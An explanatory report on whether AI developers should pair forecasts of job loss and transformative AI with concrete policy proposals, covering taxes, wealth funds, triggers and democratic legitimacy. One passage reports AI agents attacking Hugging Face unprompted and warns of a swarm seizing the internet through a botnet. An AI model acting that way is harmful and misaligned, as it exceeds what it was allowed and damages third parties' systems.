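# Should AI developers propose concrete policy alongside their forecasts of transformative change?

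## What do AI developers forecast, and what counts as a concrete proposal?

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several of their leaders expect AI to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and AI with effects on that scale is called transformative AI. Some also expect superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual tasks (OpenAI adds "even when they are assisted by AI"). These forecasts involve matters that governments normally handle, such as employment, taxation and national security, which raises the question of whether companies that expect upheaval from the technology they are building should also say what governments ought to do.

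"Saying what governments ought to do" can mean very different things. An executive might tell a reporter that AI companies should perhaps pay more tax, or a company might publish a bill and spend money to get it passed.

### The forecasts and their revisions

The most quoted forecast concerns office work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In a US labor force of roughly 170 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million people unemployed. He did not claim to be certain. In a September interview covered by Axios' *Washington's next big debate* (2025), he called the outcome likely enough that Anthropic felt a need to warn of it, but he did not give a probability.

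His later statements varied. He repeated the entry-level figure in a January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", as Fortune (2026) reported. In May he sounded calmer and cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that when something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he suggested, workers will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and produce perhaps ten times as much. But this adjustment takes time, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, points out that Amodei said at almost the same time that AI is moving faster than any earlier technology. By June he was more pessimistic again. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he sees "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, and thinks it may be intrinsic to a technology that copies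 human cognition so broadly.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on US employment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June. Workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had fared no worse on unemployment than other workers, although hiring of young people in the most exposed occupations had slowed. This counts against the fast end of Amodei's forecast but does not refute it, because his window of one to five years from May 2025 runs until May 2030, and McCrory's expectation of no noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment extends only to mid-2027.

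Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, retreated further. In 2023 he said flatly that jobs were going to go away. In 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, and that "my intuitions were just off", as CTV News reported. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, predicted early in 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, then said some months later that tasks are not the same as jobs. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* treats this as a retreat, which is a little unfair because Suleyman did say "tasks" the first time, though the word probably reassured few lawyers or accountants. While their chief executives softened their tone, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, which had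 grown hostile to AI. New evidence and commercial interest both favored softer forecasts, so an outsider can't easily tell which of them changed the forecasts.

Forecasts about security and the speed of AI progress have become firmer. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, so by September 2027, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also holds that AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up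 the development of their own successors. He proposes pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop more capable AI.

At least one older forecast can now be checked. In *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay from March 2021, Altman (2021) predicted that within five years computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice. By 2025 chatbots were doing both. Altman was right about what the machines would be able to do, but he says he was wrong about how quickly employers would stop needing junior staff. Two predictions are not much of a track record, but unemployment policy depends on economic forecasts like the one he got wrong.

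### Forecast, warning, principle, proposal

Executives tend to mix four kinds of statement. A forecast is a claim about what will or may happen. A warning is a forecast combined with the claim that the outcome would be bad and that somebody should prepare for it. A statement of principle sets out an aim but no means of reaching it, and a proposal is a request for a specific body to take a specific action.

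Amodei's May 2025 conversation with Axios included a forecast, a warning, a principle and a proposal. He forecast that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, and turned this into a warning by telling companies and the government to stop sugar-coating what was coming. His principle was that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage through the economic value they create. He also suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from each use of an AI model would go to the government for redistribution.

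Forecasts and proposals are worth separating because a reader can accept one and reject the other. A reader may believe an unemployment forecast but think the tax proposed in response would be a poor remedy, or dismiss the forecast as hype and still want the tax.

In this report, a proposal is concrete when it names the policy instrument, the condition that starts it, its size, who pays, and who administers it. The condition may be a trigger, which is a measured threshold, such as an unemployment rate, that starts the policy automatically. The token tax has an instrument, a rate and a payer, but Amodei gave it no starting condition and named no administrator beyond "the government". A company's policy agenda is the whole set of proposals it publishes in its own name, and a long agenda can contain few concrete proposals.

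### Five degrees of prescription

How far a company goes in telling governments what to do usually falls into one of five levels: a forecast alone, a call for attention, a menu of options, a specified policy instrument, or a draft law backed with money. A forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment can illustrate each level.

If Amodei had given only the number, a senator who heard him would have learned the size and date of the predicted change, and could have checked both against the monthly statistics. She would not have learned whether to retrain people, pay them, or try to slow the technology down, and legislators who all believed the number could still disagree about each of these options.

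She can act on a call for attention this week. "The first step is warn," Amodei told Axios, and Anthropic had already set up an Economic Index, which publishes data on how people in different occupations use Claude. Axios also gathered other ideas from Anthropic and others, including a joint congressional committee on AI and more briefings for lawmakers. In June 2026 Amodei added that governments have data that companies lack and could track displacement much more closely. These measures are cheap and would show whether unemployment was heading toward 10 percent and whether AI was the cause, but they would not help a paralegal who had already lost her job.

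A menu of options names specific policy instruments. Amodei's June essay lists wage insurance, which pays workers who have to take a lower-paid job the difference between their old and new salaries. It also lists tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, training grants, and better matching of workers to vacancies. If AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, he thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary, perhaps a universal basic income funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. The senator now has a rough sequence, with incentives first and income support if things get bad, but she still can't tell whether 12 percent unemployment is bad enough or what the tax rate would be. Amodei leaves this open because he thinks the right measures depend on what kind of displacement arrives. That is a fair reason, but without a rate, those who would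 pay the tax have nothing specific to object to.

Once a company proposes a specific policy, outsiders can estimate its effects. Axios suggested that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as Amodei expects. At 3 percent, the tax would raise $1 trillion a year only if annual AI revenue reached about $33 trillion, roughly the output of the entire US economy. The tax might still be a good idea, but at that rate it would pay for mass income support only if AI had become most of the economy.

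The fullest early specimen is the American Equity Fund in Altman's 2021 essay. Companies above a certain valuation would hand over 2.5 percent of their market value each year in shares, and owners of private land would pay 2.5 percent of its value in dollars. Every citizen over 18 would receive an annual distribution. Altman started from 50 trillion dollars of US companies and 30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double in a decade, and took off 15 percent for the fall in value that the tax itself would cause:

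(100 + 60) trillion × 0.85 = 136 trillion

136 trillion × 0.025 = 3.4 trillion a year

3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults ≈ 13,600 dollars each

He rounded this to 13,500. He suggested that federal assessors or local governments could value the land. Under his proposal, the full rate would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 percent from the day the law passed, with smaller distributions before that.

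Altman's fund is specific enough to check against Amodei's forecast, and the check reveals a fault that nobody could find in a menu of policy options. The fund's full rate starts only after GDP has risen by half, but Amodei's forecast is about jobs. In one scenario he sketched for Axios, the economy grows 10 percent a year while 20 percent of people have no work. GDP would then take a little over four years to rise by half, so the full dividend would arrive near the end of his one-to-five-year window, long after many of the layoffs. If unemployment reached 15 percent while GDP stayed flat, the full rate would never start.

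Specialists could also evaluate the proposal. *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022) records a seminar held in early 2022 by the research organization GovAI. The tax economist William Gale praised the idea of making everybody an owner, but warned that if the government taxes companies and land, people will move their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts.

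The most concrete kind of proposal is a draft law backed with money, because a legislature can vote on it and someone is paying to bring it to a vote. Amodei announced in June 2026 that Anthropic was releasing a legislative proposal on testing frontier models and a policy framework for job displacement, and that it intended to give "substantial financial backing". By his description, the unemployment forecast was therefore paired with a framework rather than a draft law. On the economic side, a politician wrote the bill. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly managed investment fund whose returns go to citizens, which AI companies might seed with donated shares. Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the contribution compulsory, as Fortune (2026) explained in June.

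A company that drafts the law gives the public more to inspect but also gains more influence, so a proposal further along the scale is not necessarily better. Part of that influence is agenda-setting, which is influence over the problems and options a political body considers rather than over its decision. The more serious worry is regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

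### From 2021 to 2026

Companies' proposals have not become steadily more concrete. Altman's 2021 fund proposal was already near the top of the scale, though he offered it "in the spirit of a conversation starter". At the GovAI seminar a year later, he told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously and to assume that his economic and policy predictions were probably bad. He said he was "well out of [his] depth" on policy.

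Altman was more confident about safety policy. In May 2023 he proposed to a Senate committee that a US or global agency license the most powerful AI systems, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023). Tech Brew (2023) reported that he suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. These were specific policy proposals, but on jobs he mostly offered a forecast. Semafor reported that he told the senators AI would "entirely automate away some jobs" and would create better ones.

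In early 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sent recommendations to the White House for its AI Action Plan. By then the climate for regulation had changed. Altman testified to the Senate again in May and asked for sensible regulation that "does not slow us down", which Fortune (2025) compared with his request two years earlier for a licensing agency. Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York that year, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei has since written that such measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible".

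The longer documents came in 2026. In April, OpenAI published a set of economic ideas that included the wealth fund, retraining and a four-day week (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic published its legislative proposal and jobs framework in June. Amodei's September essay added a three-step plan for pacing. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

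People who have thought about whether companies should be doing this disagree at different points:

- Amodei holds that the producers of the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and he now brings draft policy along with the warning.
- Altman's position in 2022 was that technologists should be trusted on the technology and that their policy ideas are at most a place to start talking.
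- Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should get to regulate itself at all, and wants the public to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.
- Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, argued at the Axios event in 2025 that government planners underestimate how well workers and private firms adapt without them.
- Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects to the forecasts themselves, and thinks it irresponsible to scare people about their jobs.

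## Why might a company that forecasts upheaval owe the public a proposal?

When OpenAI published its economic ideas in April 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said it was "simply not good enough to wave your hands" and list everything that was going to happen without coming up with solutions. Business Standard, which reported the remark, also said Lehane had met about two dozen US senators in recent weeks to discuss similar ideas.

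The remark does not explain why the companies that build the technology should be the ones to find solutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and the journalists who question them have offered four reasons: developers know first what is coming, they are causing the disruption, laws take a long time to write, and a proposal shows that a developer means its forecast seriously.

### What Clark told Klein and Thompson

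Two interviewers had already pressed this question on Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and has worked on policy there and at OpenAI. On The Ezra Klein Show's *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), the journalist Ezra Klein pointed out that people had been holding conferences about AI and jobs since long before ChatGPT. He still saw almost nothing that a government could use if entry-level jobs became scarce in many industries at once, and he asked Clark whether there was any policy for it.

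"We don't have clear policy ideas," Clark said, only generalized anxiety. One reason he gave was that elected officials respond to what happens to their own constituents, and Anthropic had only recently managed to break down its usage data by state. It could now show a politician from Indiana how people there use AI, alongside the state's main sources of employment.

Clark then listed some options: longer unemployment benefits for the hardest-hit occupations, apprenticeships and, if things got worse, larger social programs or subsidized jobs, which he expected economic growth to pay for. Klein called the answer depressing. He said that people don't want to live on unemployment benefits, and that retraining had a poor record when manufacturing jobs went abroad. Clark defended the longer benefits, saying that people who can't afford to keep looking for work take worse-paid jobs, so more time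 to search helps them. Klein answered that more time helps when a disruption is temporary, but if AI keeps improving, someone who moves into data center construction may find those jobs disappearing too.

Clark had named several policy instruments, but no amounts, no starting conditions and no payer more definite than a growing economy.

In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked Clark whether he agreed with Amodei's forecast of unemployment as high as 20 percent. Clark said he did not, because such an outcome is "a choice that we can make". If AI made a great deal of money in one part of the economy while destroying jobs in another, society could choose to create more jobs in teaching or nursing and subsidize their wages.

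This answer perhaps makes a stronger case for proposals than Clark intended. If unemployment depends on what governments choose, a forecast is incomplete until the forecaster explains which choices lead to which outcome. Anthropic's own forecasting tools do not yet do this. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the scenario explorer the company released that September "leaves out policy responses", as Anthropic acknowledges in the tool itself. A senator could not use it to see how a law would change any of the three futures it shows.

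### Developers see the capabilities first

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. Frontier developers learn what their models can do before governments do.
2. A government can't prepare for a change that it doesn't see coming.
3. Whoever sees an upheaval early should help others prepare for it.

Therefore, developers should propose ways to prepare.

Amodei recalls that Anthropic could see where AI was heading when most policymakers saw something like the latest consumer app or cryptocurrency. Clark made a similar point on The Ezra Klein Show, saying that people who work with the models develop strong intuitions about what the models can do, and that few public officials have had the chance to do so. Scientists at the US Department of Energy began to have their own ideas for using AI only after several hack days and meetings with the companies. Even insiders fall behind quickly,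 as Clark found when he came back from paternity leave and Anthropic's new systems surprised him.

But a developer can know what its model can do without knowing what employers will do with it. Anthropic's own senior people disagree about jobs. Clark guessed that unemployment among college graduates would be higher in three years, "but not by much", which is much milder than Amodei's forecast. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and McCrory, the company's calmer head of economics, agree that early-career workers in highly exposed roles are the most vulnerable, but disagree about whether those workers' troubles are the start of a catastrophe or a normal adjustment. Early access to a model won't settle that disagreement. Anthropic's scenario explorer has a related weakness, since it calculates GDP from how much AI helps the economy produce, without accounting for whether people who have lost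 their incomes could still buy the output.

Amodei cites a version of this objection in his June essay, the point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic tradeoffs. He directs it at governments, but a company that designs a tax has the same problem. A company can't learn by training a model whether a laid-off bookkeeper would rather have a wage subsidy, a shorter working week or a slower rollout of AI. Amodei's company partly concedes this in its announcement of the June frameworks, acknowledging that workers and unions know things about how AI is changing jobs "that no dataset tells us".

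A defender can reply that a company can contribute what it knows without understanding the whole economy. Anthropic knows a good deal about which tests reveal a dangerous capability. It can also see how people use its product. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) reports that users were increasingly handing whole tasks to Claude instead of working through them with it. This kind of knowledge gives developers good reason to make detailed proposals about testing and measurement, but much less reason to recommend a tax rate.

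An older argument from AI safety forums is that laboratories should at least publish their own risk estimates and say under what conditions government should step in, even if they don't propose a full policy agenda. One forum critic, writing while California was debating SB 1047, its 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, complained that Anthropic's policy team had recommended little beyond voluntary commitments and measuring risks. The critic did not claim to have a strong case that Anthropic was sabotaging regulation, but worried that its technical staff might not notice if it were, because they tend to assume that policy is complicated and somebody else's job. Published estimates would make this easier to notice, since employees could compare them with what the company's lobbyists told legislators.

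Under the forum proposal, the company supplies the starting condition and leaves others to choose the instrument, its size, who pays and who administers it. The company stays closer to what it knows, but it still has to make some value judgments. Suppose a laboratory estimates a 2 percent chance that a model will help somebody build a biological weapon. The estimate is technical, but whether 2 percent is too high depends on how much risk people will accept. Even so, if the laboratory names 2 percent as its limit, legislators have a figure they can reject.

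*Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) has since proposed that large developers publish a risk report at least every six months, with enough reasoning for a reader to reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Under the proposal, a government agency could act if a model posed a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm. Anthropic does not attach a probability to "significant", so the forum critics would get only half of what they wanted.

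### Developers are causing the disruption

A company that knew nothing special about AI might still owe the public something if it was responsible for the upheaval:

1. Frontier developers are helping to cause the disruption that they forecast, and they expect to profit from it.
2. Whoever profits from causing a disruption should help repair the damage.
3. Repairing damage to a whole labor market takes public policy.

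Therefore, developers should help work out that policy.

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) writes that some displacement may be an intrinsic consequence of the technology and that "our responsibility is to prepare for it and respond to it". It also holds that AI companies with transformative returns must ensure that those returns are broadly shared.

Clark also spoke of responsibility when Thompson asked why a company would advertise that its success might put tens of millions of people out of work. Thompson pointed out that Henry Ford could have correctly predicted that cars would kill hundreds of thousands of Americans every decade, but did not talk that way. Clark answered that technology companies had lost a lot of trust by making rosy predictions, especially about social media, and that it would be "negligent" not to point out how AI could go wrong. This is a reason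 for Anthropic to warn people, but it does not yet commit the company to proposing anything.

Responsibility for causing upheaval may not oblige Anthropic to design policy. A chemical company that pollutes a river owes the people downstream a cleanup and an end to the dumping, but few of them would want it to draft the law on clean water. Similarly, an AI company would owe the public payment for the damage or a slowdown.

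Klein pressed Clark on slowing down, saying that every company claims to want caution about recursive self-improvement, but moving faster is almost the only advantage any of them has over the others. Clark replied that if you explained recursive self-improvement to people on the street, most would want some form of regulation. This frustrated Klein, because the leaders of AI companies know how little Congress has passed, and he thought they were treating regulation as a "deus ex machina", the god who comes down at the end of a play and fixes everything. Clark answered that some of the work could start without a new law. He said companies were beginning to test their own systems for signs of self-improvement, and an outside check that they were really doing so would already help a lot.

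Anthropic argues, fairly convincingly, that a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to the others. It therefore wants any government rules on the pace of job displacement to apply to every company, and it would support such rules if unemployment reached about 10 percent. If Anthropic is right, a company can't do much about that pace by itself, and proposing a common rule is a large part of what it can do.

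The reply works less well for money, because no company needs its rivals' permission to write a check. Alongside its frameworks, Anthropic committed $350 million, of which $200 million will go to research on promising policies and $150 million to a fellowship program for people early in their careers. None of this is compensation for laid-off workers, but a rough calculation shows what it would amount to if it were. In a labor force of 170 million, a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent adds 8.5 million unemployed people:

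$350 million ÷ 8.5 million ≈ $41 each

Thompson puts Anthropic's revenue in March 2026 at a rate of more than $20 billion a year, all of which would have come to roughly $2,400 each. Even an extremely generous company could not replace a month or two of ordinary wages, so repair on this scale needs taxes and public programs. But a company that accepts this could ask to be taxed and let others design the tax. Anthropic comes close when it says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", though it doesn't suggest how large that share might be.

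### Laws take longer than models

The argument from time is the one that Amodei develops most fully:

1. Laws usually take years to pass, while AI capabilities change within months.
2. In a crisis, legislators reach for drafts that already exist.

Therefore, somebody must write the drafts before the crisis, and the companies that expect one should write some of them.

Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In June 2026 he welcomed the first signs of government action but worried that they were at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic adds that disease surveillance, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis". Income support had a similar problem during the pandemic. Many US states ran unemployment insurance on old computer systems that could not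 handle the number of claims, took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Money and political will were not enough because nobody had prepared the systems needed to deliver the aid.

Klein had explained why drafts matter in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on high-impact careers. Political scientists describe lawmaking as a punctuated equilibrium, in which nothing happens for a long time and then a great deal happens at once. When it does, legislators use the ideas already available. Klein therefore advised people to put their ideas "on the shelf, not in your drawer", where others can find them, and to get critics to attack them first. A white paper may have only seven readers, he said, but five of them may be congressional staffers who have to work on the issue. He gave the example of *Jump-Starting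 America*, a book by the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson. Most people have never read it, but Klein understood that it was important to the CHIPS bill, which subsidized American chip manufacturing.

Clark's example from AI is *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, a paper he wrote with Jess Whittlestone in 2021. By his account, the US and the UK had AI safety institutes testing companies' models within two years, though he was careful not to claim that the paper caused this.

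Policies drafted in advance are most useful in an obvious crisis, and Klein doubts there will be one. He worries less about a sudden shock, because governments respond to emergencies. He is more afraid that unemployment will rise among, say, marketing graduates while the best of them still find work, so that everyone else can tell the rest they should have worked harder. A law with a trigger would suit such a slow, uneven disruption better than a draft, because Congress could pass it in advance and it would take effect without another vote. Anthropic suggests something like this for unemployment benefits, with extensions that begin automatically and uniformly across states. But the trigger has to be tied to the right measure. The national unemployment rate could stay at 5 percent while marketing graduates struggled badly, which is one reason to watch wages and underemployment as well, as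 Anthropic recommends.

A company's draft could also crowd out better ones. A staffer with a week to write a bill will probably start from the most finished text available, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to produce it. Better drafts by people with less money may go unread. Klein also told Clark that the country already has plenty of good policies that are very hard to get through its political system. If so, another draft from a company adds little.

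One way to keep a company's draft from crowding out others is to publish several. In October 2025 Anthropic published nine groups of ideas, mostly from outside economists and policy experts of different political leanings, and stated that they did not necessarily represent its own positions. When it took positions the following June, it argued that offering concrete proposals "is useful even where the specifics are contested". OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) invites others to refine its ideas, challenge them or choose among them "through the democratic process", and by June the company had received more than 400 responses. A company still decides which outside ideas to publish and which responses to use. But its draft does not always crowd out a tougher version. OpenAI's proposal for a voluntary wealth fund did not stop Senator Sanders from proposing a compulsory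 one.

Whether company drafts crowd out better ones also depends on how many good proposals already exist. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* describes OpenAI's paper as more visionary and comprehensive than anything public bodies have produced so far, while granting that readers should suspect self-interest. Klein thinks there are already plenty of good ideas. Both may be right, but about different problems. Economists have studied unemployment insurance and retraining for decades, so a company's draft on those subjects has a lot of competition. Far fewer proposals are ready for a permanent fall in the demand for human work, so a new draft would add most there. Yet for that scenario, Anthropic lists candidate mechanisms in its framework and admits that "we are not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

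### A costly proposal shows that the forecast is meant

The last argument treats a proposal as evidence about the company that makes it:

1. A forecast costs nothing to make and may serve as advertising for a powerful product.
2. A company that didn't believe its forecast would be unlikely to ask for measures that cost it a lot.

Therefore, a company that asks for costly measures gives outsiders a reason to think that it means what it says.

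Amodei uses this reasoning when he describes Anthropic's June proposals, and the money behind them, as "first steps to signal our seriousness". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* observes that the company is asking for regulation of its own business, and that it has used this position before to distinguish itself from competitors that lobby against oversight. Anthropic may therefore regain some of what it gives up through a better reputation, which would weaken the signal.

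A trigger weakens it further, in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a company offers to pay a special tax of $10 billion if unemployment reaches 10 percent. The expected cost of the offer is the probability that the company privately assigns to that outcome, multiplied by the tax:

a company that expects it with 20 percent probability: 0.20 × $10 billion = $2 billion

a company that expects it with 1 percent probability: 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million

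Triggers may be good policy, but an offer to pay only if the forecast comes true is poor evidence that the company believes it, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning can make the same offer at a twentieth of the expected cost. Accepting a cost that begins now is better evidence. Mandatory outside testing of frontier models, for example, would cost Anthropic money whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

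Critics of OpenAI think the company gave up nothing by publishing its April paper. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, points to the pressures of a coming share sale and sees the company presenting itself, as always, as a responsible steward. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that other critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". That description is honest, but a company gives up very little by publishing exploratory ideas. Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000 each, with up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

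Anthropic has also made offers that commit it to little. In October 2025 it wrote that taxes on computing power or on the output of AI models deserved "serious study", even though they would directly reduce its revenue and profits. Supporting a study committed it to much less than supporting the taxes would have. Eight months later, its framework listed a levy on AI use only as a possible response to the worst scenario, for which the company was not ready to advocate anything specific.

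An insincere proposal can still be useful if it is specific enough to check, as the token tax was. Numbers also make it harder for a company to change its position later. Anthropic ties its responses to unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above historical peaks, and anyone can compare these levels with the official rate. OpenAI plans extra assistance once certain measures pass "pre-defined thresholds", but it is harder to hold the company to this plan until someone defines the thresholds.

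## If these choices belong to democratic bodies, what may a company do?

The main argument against company proposals is that, even if developers know a great deal and mean well, some choices need authorization from the people who will have to live with them, usually through representatives they can vote out. For example, nobody elected Anthropic to choose its 10 percent threshold, even though anyone can compare that threshold with the official unemployment rate.

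Facts matter to these choices, but people who agree on every fact can still disagree about who should receive the income that AI produces, who should support the people who lose theirs, and how much risk of a catastrophe to accept. They can also disagree about the place of work in people's lives. Some voters would want the government to put preserving jobs ahead of almost everything else, while others would happily accept an income without working. An economist can estimate what a tax on AI would raise, but she can't determine from the same data whether laid-off bookkeepers have a better claim to the money than schools do.

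On this view, a good result doesn't justify a company in making these choices itself. Suppose a very profitable AI company began paying every American adult $500 a month, on conditions it wrote itself. Many people would be better off, but the company could halve the payment the next year and they would have no say in it. Congress could also halve a payment it had enacted, but voters could then remove the members who voted for the cut.

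The principle is about who decides, so it doesn't by itself stop companies from speaking. It is also hard to apply across borders. A US law on frontier models affects workers in India and Germany who can't vote for Congress, although a company in San Francisco represents them even less.

### The companies agree, up to a point

Frontier developers say they accept the same principle. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on the most capable models, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), states that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". OpenAI says that no one lab, company or special interest group should decide the pace of AI. In April it had also left the choice among its economic ideas to the democratic process.

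In his June essay, Amodei also leaves it to "society as a whole" to work out how people will find purpose if machines outperform them, and he thinks policy can at best give society more time to do so. Anthropic wants more public investment in work such as teaching and care, partly to keep paid jobs available for people who want them. It admits that this reason rests on a value judgment "which not everyone shares".

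These statements rule out less than they seem to. A company could write a bill, pay for the advertisements supporting it and draft the speeches, and Congress would still "ultimately determine" the rules by voting. OpenAI's objection is to private companies "acting alone", which does not rule out acting together with a government. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published a day after the blueprint is more direct, since it gives "shape policies that advance our mission" as one reason for talking to governments. OpenAI's *Our approach to public policy* describes the company's direct lobbying as "providing policymakers with insight into AI and its societal impacts", which is accurate but incomplete, because lobbying also aims to persuade policymakers.

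The problem is older than AI. A commentary from Copenhagen Business School points out that most democracies don't clearly specify companies' roles in making rules and in following them, so it's unclear what to hold a company accountable for.

### One tax, four acts

The example of a tax on AI use helps show what the principle forbids. A company that favored the tax could publish an analysis of it, draft the bill, pay for a campaign to pass it, or refuse to release a product until Congress passed it.

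Anthropic has already published a short analysis. Its June framework explains that the United States taxes wages more heavily than income from capital, so the government will collect a smaller share of the economy if AI shifts income from workers to owners. With made-up rates of 30 percent on wages and 15 percent on capital, the government collects 24 of every 100 dollars when workers earn 60 of them, but only 21 when workers earn 40. The framework then lists possible ways to raise more money, including a levy on AI use, which the government could measure in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), computing power or revenue.

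Press coverage can make even mild analysis read as advocacy. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) opens by reporting that Amodei "called on governments to tax AI companies". His essay listed such taxes as one option, and only if demand for labor fell permanently. The article gives this condition two paragraphs later, but a busy legislator may have read only the headline.

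Political scientists have long argued that putting an idea in front of legislators is a form of power. "Two Faces of Power" (1962), by Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, argued that people exercise power when they win a vote in the city council, and also when they keep an awkward issue from reaching it. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), added the power to shape what people want, so that they never think of objecting. Both theories give readers a reason to check what a company's analysis leaves out, though neither forbids the company to publish it. Anthropic's list of revenue sources is fairly broad, with taxes that AI companies would pay and consumption taxes that would fall on everybody. The list omits a higher corporate income tax and a tax on large fortunes, though Anthropic claims only to name "a few candidate mechanisms".

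A ready-made list can also fill the agenda before others make proposals. In January 2026 OpenAI sent proposals to candidates in the US midterm elections (Jones, 2026, *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections*). They included free access to basic AI tools, a national tracker for productivity gains, and support for public-benefit corporate structures, the kind OpenAI itself has. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the list answered questions candidates had been asking him. If so, candidates who asked a developer for ideas about AI policy received ones that suited it. OpenAI's research grants are for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", so they too extend the company's own list. Salvaggio accuses OpenAI of trying to "consolidate the policy imagination", which is close to what Lukes had in mind. A few grants of $100,000 are unlikely to achieve this, but they would do more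 to spread OpenAI's ideas than to test rival ones.

Drafting the bill gives a company more influence, because much of a tax is in its definitions. Take two companies that each earn $10 million, one by selling 1 trillion tokens at $10 per million and the other by selling 10 trillion at $1 per million. A tax of 3 percent on revenue costs each of them $300,000. A levy per token that raises the same total of $600,000 treats them very differently:

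$600,000 ÷ 11 trillion tokens ≈ 5.5 cents per million tokens

the expensive seller: 1 trillion tokens ≈ $55,000

the cheap seller: 10 trillion tokens ≈ $545,000

Both versions tax AI use and raise the same amount of money, and most voters would never notice the difference between them. A developer of expensive models could sincerely support such a tax, draft it as a levy per token, and leave a rival with cheaper models paying ten times as much.

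Theorists disagree most about whether a company may draft policy at all. In the 2000s, the management scholars Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo developed a theory of political corporate social responsibility. They observed that global companies already did some of the work of governments, for example by setting labor standards in countries that did not enforce their own. They concluded that companies should earn the right to this role by opening their decisions to public debate with the people affected. On this theory, a company could help write the tax if unions, customers and rivals had a real part in the discussion. But the theory is strongest where no capable government exists, and the US Congress is capable of levying taxes.

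Moriarty and Hussain (2018), in *Accountable to Whom?*, reject this role. They distinguish "supervising authorities", who hold others accountable, from "functionaries", who answer to others, and they object that Palazzo and Scherer turn companies from functionaries into supervising authorities. They would give companies no policymaking role in such arrangements and leave policymaking to political NGOs and other groups that meet a standard for representing people. *Accountable to Whom?* opens with a warning from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas about powerful corporations that exercise political authority "without being legitimated for this". If Moriarty and Hussain's rule covered the tax, a developer could presumably tell the Treasury how many tokens it sold, as a functionary would, but could not write the bill. They were criticizing a model in which companies take part in governance, so applying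 the rule to every contact with a legislature stretches their argument somewhat.

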